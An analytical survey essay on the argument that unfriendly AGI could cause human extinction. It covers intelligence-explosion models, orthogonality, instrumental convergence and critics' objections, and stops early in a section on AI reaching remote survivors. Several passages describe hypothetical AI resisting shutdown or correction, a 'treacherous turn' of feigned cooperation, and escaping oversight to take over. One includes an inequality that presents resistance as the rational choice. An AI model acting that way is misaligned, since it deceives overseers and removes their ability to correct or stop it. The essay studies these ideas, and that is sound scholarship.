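# Unfriendly artificial general intelligence and human extinction: the case, the argument that AI could reach everyone, and the objections

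## What unfriendly AI means and what the extinction claim has to show

Unfriendly artificial intelligence is hypothetical advanced AI whose goals conflict with human survival. Some researchers argue that such a system could rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability and then kill everyone. According to the reach argument, it could also find, contact, influence or kill people whom a pandemic, a nuclear war or an asteroid would miss, because it could search, adapt and persist. Nobody has built such a system, so the case rests on theory, scenario studies and evidence about separate parts of the argument.

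The idea reached a wide public in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by many leading technologists. It said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the possible causes of human extinction that scholars have proposed, reports the statement but notes that many research leaders consider such an outcome highly unlikely. The statement gives no mechanism or probability, which is partly why people with very different views could sign it. Pandemics and nuclear war are also odd comparisons for a claim about extinction, since on ÓhÉigeartaigh's reading of the literature either would probably leave survivors.

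### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. A superintelligence is far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work, including strategy and persuasion. The usual account of how AGI could quickly lead to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and those systems then do the research better.

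The word "unfriendly" goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In April 2001 he circulated the first version of a long text on "Friendly AI" with an email headed *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001). The June version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. This definition concerns outward behaviour. Yudkowsky stated explicitly that a Friendly AI need not contain a copy of human friendship, and by the same measure an unfriendly AI need not feel ill will.

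Researchers now more often use "misaligned", which describes a system whose goals differ from those its developers intended. The two words overlap, but they are not synonyms. A chatbot that flatters its users when its developers wanted candour is misaligned, but it does not threaten human survival. An AI can also be unfriendly without being misaligned. The cult Aum Shinrikyo, as ÓhÉigeartaigh notes, hoped to kill everyone except its own several thousand members. If such a group successfully built an AI to share that aim, the AI would be unfriendly even though it had exactly the goals its developers intended.

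### Hostility and indifference

A hostile AI would aim to kill people, whereas an indifferent one would have some other goal, and people or the things they need to live would be obstacles to it.

Films have made hostile machines the familiar image of unfriendly AI. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction from the same period as Yudkowsky's text, uses the machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator* as examples of "unFriendly" AI but criticizes Hollywood for misunderstanding the problem. It argues that people expect other minds to behave in human ways because they have only ever dealt with other people. But what feels natural in a human mind took millions of years to evolve, and according to the article there is no reason to expect the same machinery to appear on its own in source code.

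The classic argument requires only that an AI be indifferent to humans. In an early example from Yudkowsky's 2001 text, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers, and the AI converts the entire Solar System into computing hardware, exterminating humanity along the way. Yudkowsky presented this as a story a sceptic might tell against a careless definition of friendliness. He replied that everyone in the audience already recognises the behaviour as unfriendly, and that designers might be able to build an AI that understands that judgement too.

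A later version of the example uses paperclips instead of mathematics. It appears in a list of propositions that Yudkowsky put to the economist Bryan Caplan, asking which he denied. Yudkowsky argued that a machine that maximises paperclips does not hate anyone, but it could use the atoms in human bodies, so leaving people alive would mean making fewer paperclips. Caplan (2016) answered point by point and accepted at the outset that AIs are not "automatically nice".

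Two theoretical arguments support these stories. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrow version of the thesis that an agent's intelligence and final goals are independent. Omohundro (2008) argues that, unless designers take special precautions, goal-driven systems will try to acquire resources regardless of the danger to others. ÓhÉigeartaigh's own sketch of how AGI could cause human extinction also involves an indifferent system. It is highly capable but not fully aligned, treats human oversight as an obstacle, gets around it, and perhaps modifies the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes.

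Conflict with an AI is easier to believe in if the AI is indifferent to humans, because nobody has to explain where the malice would come from. But indifference makes extinction harder to explain. A hostile system would always have a reason to look for the last survivors, however remote. An indifferent one would have that reason only if the survivors could still obstruct it or had something it could use. Otherwise, its projects would have to make the whole planet unlivable as a by-product.

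### Extinction and the outcomes short of it

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating several different outcomes as one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, preprint, October 2026) examines which protective barriers would have to fail before AI could destroy humanity, and devotes much of its analysis to distinguishing these outcomes.

Human extinction means that no humans are left alive, as in the Riemann story. A disaster that killed billions would not qualify if anyone survived, although some forecasting studies count fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction.

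In a civilisational collapse, people survive but suffer a large and lasting loss of the institutions, industry and technology that support the present world. For example, a failure in AI-run control systems could cut off electricity across several continents. Communications, transport and food distribution would then fail and states would dissolve, leaving farming communities in scattered regions. Humanity might still recover, even if it took centuries. Sienicki and Sienicki classify a collapse as existential only if humanity has permanently lost the capacity to rebuild.

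Permanent disempowerment could leave people numerous and even rich, and it could happen without a disaster. Governments and firms might hand one decision after another to AI systems that decide faster or better. Each handover might be sensible in itself, but eventually nobody would have the knowledge or the means to take the decisions back.

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems seize effectively all power from humans. It could end in extinction or stop at disempowerment. In the second case, AI systems might, for example, gain control of military command and communications within a week and then leave humans alive under supervision.

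Existential catastrophe covers extinction and also any permanent loss of humanity's potential that leaves people alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a large survey of AI researchers whose answers concern human extinction "or an equivalently bad outcome", so it is impossible to tell from them how much of the worry is about everyone dying. Global catastrophe is a still wider term with no agreed definition, but one threshold in the literature is ten million deaths. That is roughly one in eight hundred people now alive, so a global catastrophe can fall far short of extinction.

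### The claim as a chain of steps

Written out in full, the claim that an unfriendly AI will cause human extinction has six steps.

1. AI systems become far more capable than humans.
2. At least one of these systems has goals that conflict with human survival.
3. That system escapes correction. People do not notice the problem in time, or they notice and cannot retrain the system, confine it or switch it off.
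4. It gains enough power over the physical world to threaten people everywhere.
5. It kills nearly everyone or lets them die.
6. No viable group survives. Any remnant is smaller than the minimum viable population, the smallest number of survivors from which the species could recover, or lacks the means to stay alive.

The order can vary, since a system could gather power long before anyone tried to correct it. AI could also contribute to a catastrophe through harmful human use, organisational failure or competition between developers, which Sienicki and Sienicki also describe. A person who uses an obedient AI to do harm does not need it to have goals of its own. Preventing a step in this chain therefore lowers the risk from unfriendly AI but may not reduce these other risks.

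With S₁ to S₆ for the six steps, the probability of the whole chain is

P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁, S₂) × … × P(S₆ | S₁, …, S₅)

where each factor is the probability of a step given that all the earlier ones have already happened. Six factors of 90 per cent would give a product of about 53 per cent, so a person could find every single step very likely and still regard the conclusion as little better than a coin toss. (The 90 per cent is for illustration; nobody has measured these factors.) Multiplication can mislead in the other direction too. A system clever enough to get past its overseers is probably also better than most at acquiring power, and anyone who fills in the later factors has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. Treating the steps as independent would make the total too low.

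Sienicki and Sienicki use a coarser version of the same accounting. They write the probability of an existential outcome that passes through a catastrophe as p_cat × (1 − Q_cat), where p_cat is the probability of a civilisation-scale AI-related catastrophe and Q_cat is the probability that, given such a catastrophe, humanity avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. A separate term covers outcomes that arrive without a catastrophe, such as gradual disempowerment. The paper's formulas organise these quantities without estimating any of them, but separating them is still useful because people arguing about AI risk often confuse how likely a disaster is with how likely anyone is to survive it.

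### Why evidence for one step does not carry over to the next

Sienicki and Sienicki write that each arrow in such a sequence needs a separate empirical or theoretical argument. The need for this becomes clear when one tries to use a real piece of evidence.

A superhuman score on a mathematics test is evidence of capability on that kind of task. It shows nothing about the system's goals and very little about its power, which also depends on the tools, money, permissions and human help available to it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the same model poses different risks when it answers single questions than when it runs for days with access to outside systems. They add that a less capable system in a critical job can do serious damage, though they do not claim that such a system could cause extinction.

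*What is Friendly AI?* gives a hypothetical example of an AI resisting correction. The AI works in a car factory and has one absolute goal, to paint cars green. When the factory switches to red, the AI resists having its goal changed because it predicts that it would then paint fewer green cars. The article adds that an "infantlike" AI that tried this would probably not have much luck. An experiment showing that an AI tends to resist correction therefore doesn't show that it would succeed against competent opposition.

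The extinction claim also has to show more than enormous power or mass death. A system could hold enormous power and leave people alive, and a process could kill most people without killing all of them.

The final steps distinguish the extinction claim from every lesser claim about AI risk, and they need their own argument because humans are very hard to eliminate. More than eight billion people live in almost every environment on Earth, differ greatly in how much they depend on electricity, trade and government, and respond to threats. ÓhÉigeartaigh argues that a catastrophe would have to remove virtually all humans across that range of environments and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. The human ability to learn about the threat and respond to it would also have to fall short. His review cites a climate model estimate that a nuclear war between Russia and the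 United States would kill over five billion people, mostly through famine. That would still leave around three billion, and he judges that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. He calls total extinction "a very high bar" even for several such threats combined.

One of the central disagreements is how far this reassurance extends to AI. Dispersal protects people well against a hazard that spreads and then dies out, but it may protect them less well against an opponent that keeps trying to reach them. The reach argument depends on that difference.

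Survivors can rebuild after a collapse, but extinction is permanent, so any protection against it has to work before the last people die.

### Which evidence bears on which step

| Step | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| AI becomes far more capable than humans | Models of self-improvement; records of how much AI research AI systems already do |
| Its goals conflict with human survival | Theory about goals; observed behaviour of existing systems |
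| It escapes correction | Observed unauthorised actions; tests of monitoring and shutdown |
| It gains enough power | Experiments on persuasion; scenario studies |
| It kills nearly everyone or lets them die | Arguments about what a system in control would do; scenario studies; data on how many people anyone can locate and contact |
| No viable group survives | Population data; scenario studies; estimates of the minimum viable population |

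Surveys and forecasts cover the whole chain at once by collecting people's overall judgements. ÓhÉigeartaigh explains that researchers fall back on them because there are no past cases to count for entirely unprecedented developments, so assessments must draw mainly on the subjective opinion of experts.

Nobody can test extinction by experiment, so Sienicki and Sienicki propose measuring smaller things, such as how often overseers detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time to act, and how often an intervention works after detection. Both measurements concern whether an AI can escape correction. The nearest substitutes for measuring survival after a catastrophe are local disasters and recovery exercises, but the rate at which communities recover from those does not directly give the odds that a whole civilisation would recover.

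## The theoretical case: self-improvement and goals that conflict with human survival

The theoretical case rests on two claims. The first is that an AI able to do AI research might soon far exceed human ability. The second is that its goals would probably conflict with human survival unless its developers had found a way to prevent that. Neither claim implies the other, and some critics accept one and reject the other.

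### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, published the original argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

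Good described a single step, from one machine to a better one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument relies on the step repeating, which makes it recursive self-improvement. The result also depends on how much each round helps the next. If every improvement were half as large as the one before, even an endless series would add up to only twice the first.

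Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). Each fission in a pile of uranium releases neutrons that can cause further fissions. The reaction grows exponentially if each fission causes even slightly more than one other on average, and dies out if the average is slightly below one. In Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in 1942, the average was about 1.0006. By analogy, years of modest returns from self-improvement would not show that returns will stay modest, since a small change could carry the process over the threshold.

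### A model of the feedback

A simple equation makes the disagreement more precise. Let C be capability, and let the rate at which research raises it depend on C itself:

dC/dt = a·C^r

The constant a sets the overall speed. The exponent r measures the returns to research, meaning how strongly the pace of progress responds to a rise in capability. Doubling capability doubles the pace if r = 1, less than doubles it if r is below 1, and more than doubles it if r is above 1.

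If a = 1 per year and C starts at 1, the solutions are (1 + t/2)² for r = 0.5, e^t for r = 1, and 1/(1 − t/2)² for r = 1.5, with t in years.

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | diverges |

After a year the curves are still close enough that they could be hard to tell apart with a rough measure of capability. At two years the formula for r = 1.5 divides by zero, so the curve has a vertical asymptote, which is all "singularity" means here. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects capability literally to become infinite. The usual view is that the equation would stop describing reality before then, perhaps after capability had grown by many orders of magnitude.

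The value of r depends on two opposing effects. In a growth model by the economist Charles Jones, more researchers produce more ideas, but they also duplicate one another's work, and ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Let λ, which is at most 1, measure how much of the benefit of extra researchers survives the duplication, and let β measure how quickly ideas get harder to find. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that C is their computational efficiency. The research workforce is then the available compute multiplied by C. Ord shows that with compute held constant the model reduces to the equation above, with

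r = 1 + λ − β

So r is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. For instance, if λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, r is 1.3 and the curve diverges. If β is 1.2 instead, r falls to 0.6, which gives steady progress with no explosion. Ord adds that this models an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, because it describes a rapidly growing workforce of AI researchers who are as good as human ones and leaves out the possibility that they also become smarter.

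### Bottlenecks

The equation also assumes that improvements feed back immediately. In practice, training a new model, running experiments and building chips all take time.

Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. Software has the shortest delays, because each cycle requires training a new model, and chip production has the longest, because it requires building new factories. On this account, better software and better chip designs together might produce an intelligence explosion even if the software loop is weak.

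Ord calls the time needed to go once around a loop its generation time, and proves that growth cannot diverge unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. In the r = 1.5 example, capability would stay finite if the improvements arrived in batches at fixed intervals. With one batch a year, it would go from 1 to 2 after one year and to about 4.8 after two. With two batches a year, it would reach about 8.8 after two years.

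In a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985, growth does become infinite in a finite time. AIs research and design the chips they run on, so each doubling of chip speed halves the wait for the next one. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. He considers it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI replaced human labour, settle into a much faster exponential once generation times could get no shorter, and then level off. It might level off well below the limits of intelligence itself, for example because training data lacks information about some domain.

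The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that another bottleneck is real-world experience, which is slow and risky to collect. A program can teach itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of road testing had to be safe before the next could be larger. They expect similar limits wherever knowledge comes from experiments on people or institutions. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argues that cars needed decades because current AI learns inefficiently from data, and that nothing suggests human efficiency is the ceiling.

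The example of the teenager counts against a fixed limit on how fast anything can learn to drive. It doesn't show that a drug trial or a chip factory could be finished sooner, because even a fast learner has to wait for patients to respond and concrete to set. An AI that needed only software to improve could avoid most of those delays, which is why so much of the disagreement is about AI improving its own software.

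### Thorstad's objections and the replies

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) is the most detailed philosophical critique of the idea of an intelligence explosion. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take the possibility of an explosion seriously, but in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* they say Thorstad's paper may be one of the two strongest pieces against it.

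Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI could approach human intelligence, but he denies that its intelligence would then grow explosively through many orders of magnitude. He considers explosive growth an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth so often levels off. For example, a famous model from 1960 projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing hyperbolically. The population is now a little over eight billion, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has it flattening out at around eleven billion.

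Thorstad's case against sustained growth begins with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling only because companies put vastly more labour and money into it. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because it happens as easy discoveries run out and not because human researchers lack ability.

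Bottlenecks also limit how fast an AI could improve itself. If nine-tenths of a process can go arbitrarily fast but the remaining tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Hardware has limits too. Chips overheat, factories cost billions of dollars, and transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Thorstad also doubts that more computing power brings a proportional gain in intelligence. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

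Thorstad examines two well-known defences, one of them by the philosopher David Chalmers, who proposed that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Turing, who was not much more intelligent than an average person, designed something enormously better than an average person could. Thorstad replies that this is one data point from the beginning of computing, before any of the easy discoveries had been made. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer.

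Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to popularise the subject, models the rate at which an AI's intelligence grows as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, which amounts to r = 2 in the equation above. In this model, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He supports the assumption by imagining that the system's capacity had been doubling every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, in line with the history of hardware and software. Thorstad answers that hardware capacity is not intelligence and that the effort was nowhere near constant. This seems to me a decisive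 objection to using that history as evidence for r = 2.

The record of diminishing returns is less conclusive, because the model already accounts for it with β. The eighteenfold fall in productivity happened while the researchers were human and their numbers could grow only slowly. If they had been programs running on the chips, the same progress in chips would have enlarged the workforce far more than eighteenfold. The extra labour might not have helped much, though, because chip-making also needs money and factories.

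The chess evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Ord points out, Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so linear progress in Elo is exponential progress in the odds, and there may be no fact about which scale is the natural one. Thorstad's other examples don't all use a logarithmic scale, but Ord's point still makes it hard to infer much about r from whether a performance graph is straight or curved.

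Kirk-Giannini and Davidson replied directly in *Rebooting the singularity* (2025). They separate a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. They also argue from data that strong growth is plausible. One of their 90 per cent ranges for r, corrected after a reader caught an error, runs from 0.82 to 2.42, which is wide enough to include both steady progress and an explosion. (Estimates of this kind usually give the ratio λ/β, which passes 1 at the same point as 1 + λ − β.)

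The same reader also questioned whether twice the compute would mean twice as many researchers. Kirk-Giannini replied with the example of a talented engineer called Ava. Copies of Ava would start with identical ideas, but they could retrain and work on different problems, whereas a company that keeps hiring people eventually has to take less able ones. The reader agreed that a few copies would help in proportion to their number, but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots. This is a disagreement about λ in the model, and nobody has yet run a laboratory that could settle it.

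The weaker claim doesn't depend on an asymptote. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a century of technological progress in a decade is likely even on conservative assumptions. According to Wiblin (2026), who interviewed Ord in July, Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, but warns that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year and could be dangerous. Thorstad's example of a bottleneck would still allow a tenfold speed-up.

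The speed of self-improvement matters to the extinction claim because safety research and public institutions might not speed up to match it. Ord adds that a single system with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt every successor it helped to build. Thorstad answers that the weaker growth assumptions support weaker conclusions. If AI improves more slowly, rivals have time to compete and everyone else has time to respond, and a less powerful AI might want to destroy humanity but be unable to. He observes that financial disasters, manipulation and misfired weapons don't amount to the destruction of humanity.

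Superintelligence could also arrive without an intelligence explosion. *The Problem* (2024), a position statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that human ability is not a natural stopping point for AI. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, while connecting more processors can give an AI more computing power. Within a year, AI went from never winning a Go match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Go is a favourable example because it has clear rules and an undisputed winner. Even so, it would be a strange coincidence if machine ability levelled off exactly at the human level.

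### Intelligence does not fix goals

According to the orthogonality thesis, an AI could become more capable without coming to care about people. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom states the thesis as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve an end.

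A chess program, for example, searches through possible moves and uses a scoring function to choose among the positions they lead to. If a programmer reverses the sign of that function, the program searches just as skilfully for ways to lose.

The thesis concerns what is possible, so it would be true even if every AI actually built were kind. It removes one reason for confidence that an intelligent AI would have good goals, but it doesn't establish how likely bad goals are. Thorstad mentions that one could resist the thesis by arguing that greater general intelligence might bring better moral reasoning. He adds that this would help only if the AI had a suitable moral motivation. That motivation is the difficulty, since someone can understand perfectly well why fraud is wrong and still commit it.

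### Different goals, similar means

The companion idea, instrumental convergence, is that many of the same intermediate steps are useful for very different final goals. Omohundro's example is a robot built only to play chess. By default, it would acquire resources, resist being turned off and copy itself onto other machines, because each of these would help it play more or better chess. Bostrom's list of convergent aims is preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

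The reasoning about self-preservation fits in an inequality. Suppose an AI expects to achieve an amount V_on of its goal if it keeps running, V_off if it accepts being shut down, and V_fail if it resists and loses. If q is the probability that resistance works, resisting is the better plan when

q·V_on + (1 − q)·V_fail > V_off

Suppose V_on is 100 and V_fail is 0. Even an AI with no fear of death should resist shutdown if accepting it would achieve only 10 and resistance has more than a 10 per cent chance of success. If accepting shutdown would achieve 95, because the task was nearly finished or the AI's successor would complete it, the AI should resist only if its chance of success is above 95 per cent.

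The inequality also shows why good behaviour by a weak system is limited evidence that a strong one will behave well. A weak system has a low q, so it may cooperate for the same reason that a more capable one would resist. Bostrom called this change from cooperation to resistance a treacherous turn. The argument is uncomfortable because it lets believers explain away cooperative behaviour, although resistance by a system with little chance of winning would count in their favour.

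These arguments assume an AI that compares long-term outcomes and chooses its actions accordingly. A program that answers a question and then stops has no later plans that a shutdown could interrupt.

### From designed goals to trained ones

The early arguments usually involved a programmer who writes down a goal and gets it slightly wrong. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter already distinguished this mistake, called philosophical failure, from technical failure, in which the system doesn't do what its designers think it does. He illustrated technical failure with a story, possibly apocryphal, about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It did well on the test photographs and failed in use. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

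With modern AI, technical failure is the main worry. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, starts from the fact that developers grow these systems more than they design them. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well. Developers don't write the system's goals into those numbers, and no one can yet reliably identify the goals by examining them.

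Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that training a system to succeed at long and difficult tasks will tend to produce something that behaves as if it wants things, because such tasks require overcoming one obstacle after another. They say its goals will be whatever happened to go with high scores during training. Their main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, and it produced creatures that enjoy sweet food and sex because those tastes helped them reproduce. In a different environment, those creatures invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception, which satisfy the same tastes without helping them reproduce.

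An AI might acquire preferences that lead to helpful behavior in training but different behavior once it has more power and options. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that very few possible preferences would be best satisfied by a world full of healthy, free people. They argue that a superintelligence with any other preferences would use the world's matter and energy for its own ends, and that humans could not stop it.

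MIRI's page makes the same case more strongly and briefly. It argues that a superintelligence is "very likely" to be goal-oriented and "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals, which would make it lethally dangerous. MIRI concludes that the expected outcome is human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current understanding and methods. This leaves open the possibility of a safe method, though nobody has found one yet.

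The version of the argument for trained networks gives a reason to expect bad goals, whereas the orthogonality thesis implies only that they are possible. That reason depends heavily on the comparison with evolution. Natural selection could not anticipate contraception, inspect a human brain or revise its method after a bad result. AI developers can do all of these things to some extent, because they can put a system into unusual situations, retrain it and, with difficulty, study its internal workings. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that nobody can safely rehearse the situation that matters most, in which the AI could really win. This is a good reason not to have complete confidence in testing, but a weaker reason to be nearly certain that testing will fail, and the behaviour of existing systems provides some evidence on whether it will.

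### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

Much of the criticism has appeared in newspapers and interviews, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that academics have paid it far less attention than the media have. One example is *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), which Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote for *Scientific American* with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, which humans have because they evolved as social animals that competed for survival and status. AI did not evolve that way, so in their view it would lack this drive unless somebody built it in.

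LeCun's objection is convincing against the idea of hostile machines, and it agrees with the orthogonality thesis that intelligence doesn't determine what an agent wants. But instrumental convergence doesn't depend on a drive to dominate. In a public exchange with LeCun the same year, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a robot that has to fetch coffee can't do it if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

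LeCun answered that the reason disappears once the coffee has arrived, and that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Both replies fit the inequality above, since a limited task brings V_off close to V_on, and a safeguard can make resistance count against the AI's own goal. But they work only if designers can put the intended objective into the machine, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny is possible for systems grown by training. LeCun favours a different kind of AI, in which designers would specify objectives and guardrails directly, so his optimism is partly a prediction that people will build that kind.

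### Two notions of intelligence

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality: Can we have it both ways?* (2022) that the two premises of the theoretical case use "intelligence" in different senses. The claim that AI will surpass and escape us relies on general intelligence, the broad ability that humans have, which includes thinking about whether one's goals are worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis relies only on instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. The conclusion doesn't follow if the word changes meaning, and they argue that using the same meaning in both premises makes at least one of them false.

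A defender can use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense throughout. Outwitting people, doing AI research and gaining control of resources all seem to be matters of finding means to ends, and an AI good enough at them would be dangerous whether or not it was intelligent in the fuller sense. Müller and Cannon can reply that real understanding of the world may require the ability to question one's own purposes.

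But an AI that can question its goals need not change them. It would have to judge the alternatives by some standard, most obviously its existing goals. A paperclip maximiser that considered becoming kind would notice that it would then make fewer paperclips. Humans do sometimes revise their deepest aims, perhaps because they have many that conflict, and trained networks might do the same. That would make their goals harder to predict, but not necessarily safer. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that a merely instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

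### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the discussion should focus on power, the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence, which is hard to define and impossible to measure on a single scale. An AI's power depends on the access, tools and authority that people give it, so developers and institutions can limit that power even when the AI is very capable. They recommend ordinary engineering safeguards such as monitoring, fail-safes, strict permissions and good computer security, and they don't think these depend on first working out how to give AI the right goals. They also doubt that AI will greatly surpass the best humans outside narrow fields such as chess.

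The AI Futures Project mocks the objection that machines cannot be more intelligent than humans because intelligence has no single definition. By the same reasoning, it argues, no machine could be larger than a human, because size might mean height, weight or volume, yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person. Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even though nobody can say whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

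The joke answers the objection about measurement but not the one about power. A prisoner who is cleverer than the guard still can't escape unless he can use that cleverness to influence the guard or open the lock. The AI Futures Project has a better reply, which is that people will give capable systems power because those systems are useful. The users that matter most in its scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and it expects the most aggressive adopters, not cautious hospitals, to set the pace. A company with a superintelligence could then use it to overcome other obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

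The dispute over control depends largely on how capable AI becomes. The AI Futures Project rejects the idea that control can suffice without alignment, and expects self-improvement to produce models that invalidate present estimates of what an AI can't do. Ordinary safeguards look adequate against a system with roughly human abilities, but doubtful against one that can find weaknesses nobody has thought of. Narayanan and Kapoor are confident in control partly because they expect that AI won't become much more capable than people, while their critics are pessimistic because they expect that it will. Distinguishing intelligence from power still improves the debate, because anyone who predicts extinction then has to explain how an AI's intelligence would give it power.

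### Where the argument can fail

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne reduce the argument to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and they identify four ways that could happen.

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. Thorstad's objections support a story of this kind, though a plateau has to come low enough to make people safe.
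- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would lead to such systems. The ban would have to hold despite the money and military advantage on offer to anyone who broke it.
- **Alignment.** AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity. LeCun expects something like this, and instrumental convergence is the main reason for doubt.
- **Oversight.** Some AI systems have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them. Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards would contribute here.

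Oversight has to keep working for as long as dangerous systems exist. If, for illustration, it had a 1 per cent chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one such failure over a century would be about 63 per cent.

Cappelen and colleagues also use the taxonomy to roughly estimate the probability that AI destroys humanity, which is the probability that all four stories fail. Someone who gives each story a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have failed, gets about 6 per cent, while someone who gives each a 20 per cent chance gets about 41 per cent. Moderate disagreement about each story can therefore lead to large disagreement about the probability of extinction.

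The list has no separate story in which an extremely powerful AI sets out to destroy humanity and misses some people.

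## The argument that AI could reach people whom other threats would miss

A very powerful AI that set out to destroy humanity could still overlook a fishing village or a band of hunter-gatherers, whose children might keep the species going. According to the reach argument, the AI would eventually get to them too.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument seems to have no single author, and its parts appear in texts that were mostly about something else.

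The claim about influence goes back at least to Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. He complained there that the word "superintelligence" makes people think of a machine that is good at chess or mathematics, when such a system could also be superhumanly persuasive and far better than people at predicting and manipulating social situations. But persuasion plays only a small part in his account of how an AI might kill everyone. In that account, the AI acquires machinery that can rearrange matter very quickly on a molecular scale, and then doesn't need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure. Such an AI wouldn't have to find people in remote places to kill them, because they would die when it used the land for something else.

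In his chapter on the individual risks in the Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015), Stuart Armstrong called extremely intelligent AI a unique risk because "extinction is more likely than lesser impacts". He reasoned that an AI would turn on people only if it expected to win, and would otherwise stay integrated into society. He added that an AI able to cause civilisation to collapse "could certainly drive the remaining humans to extinction".

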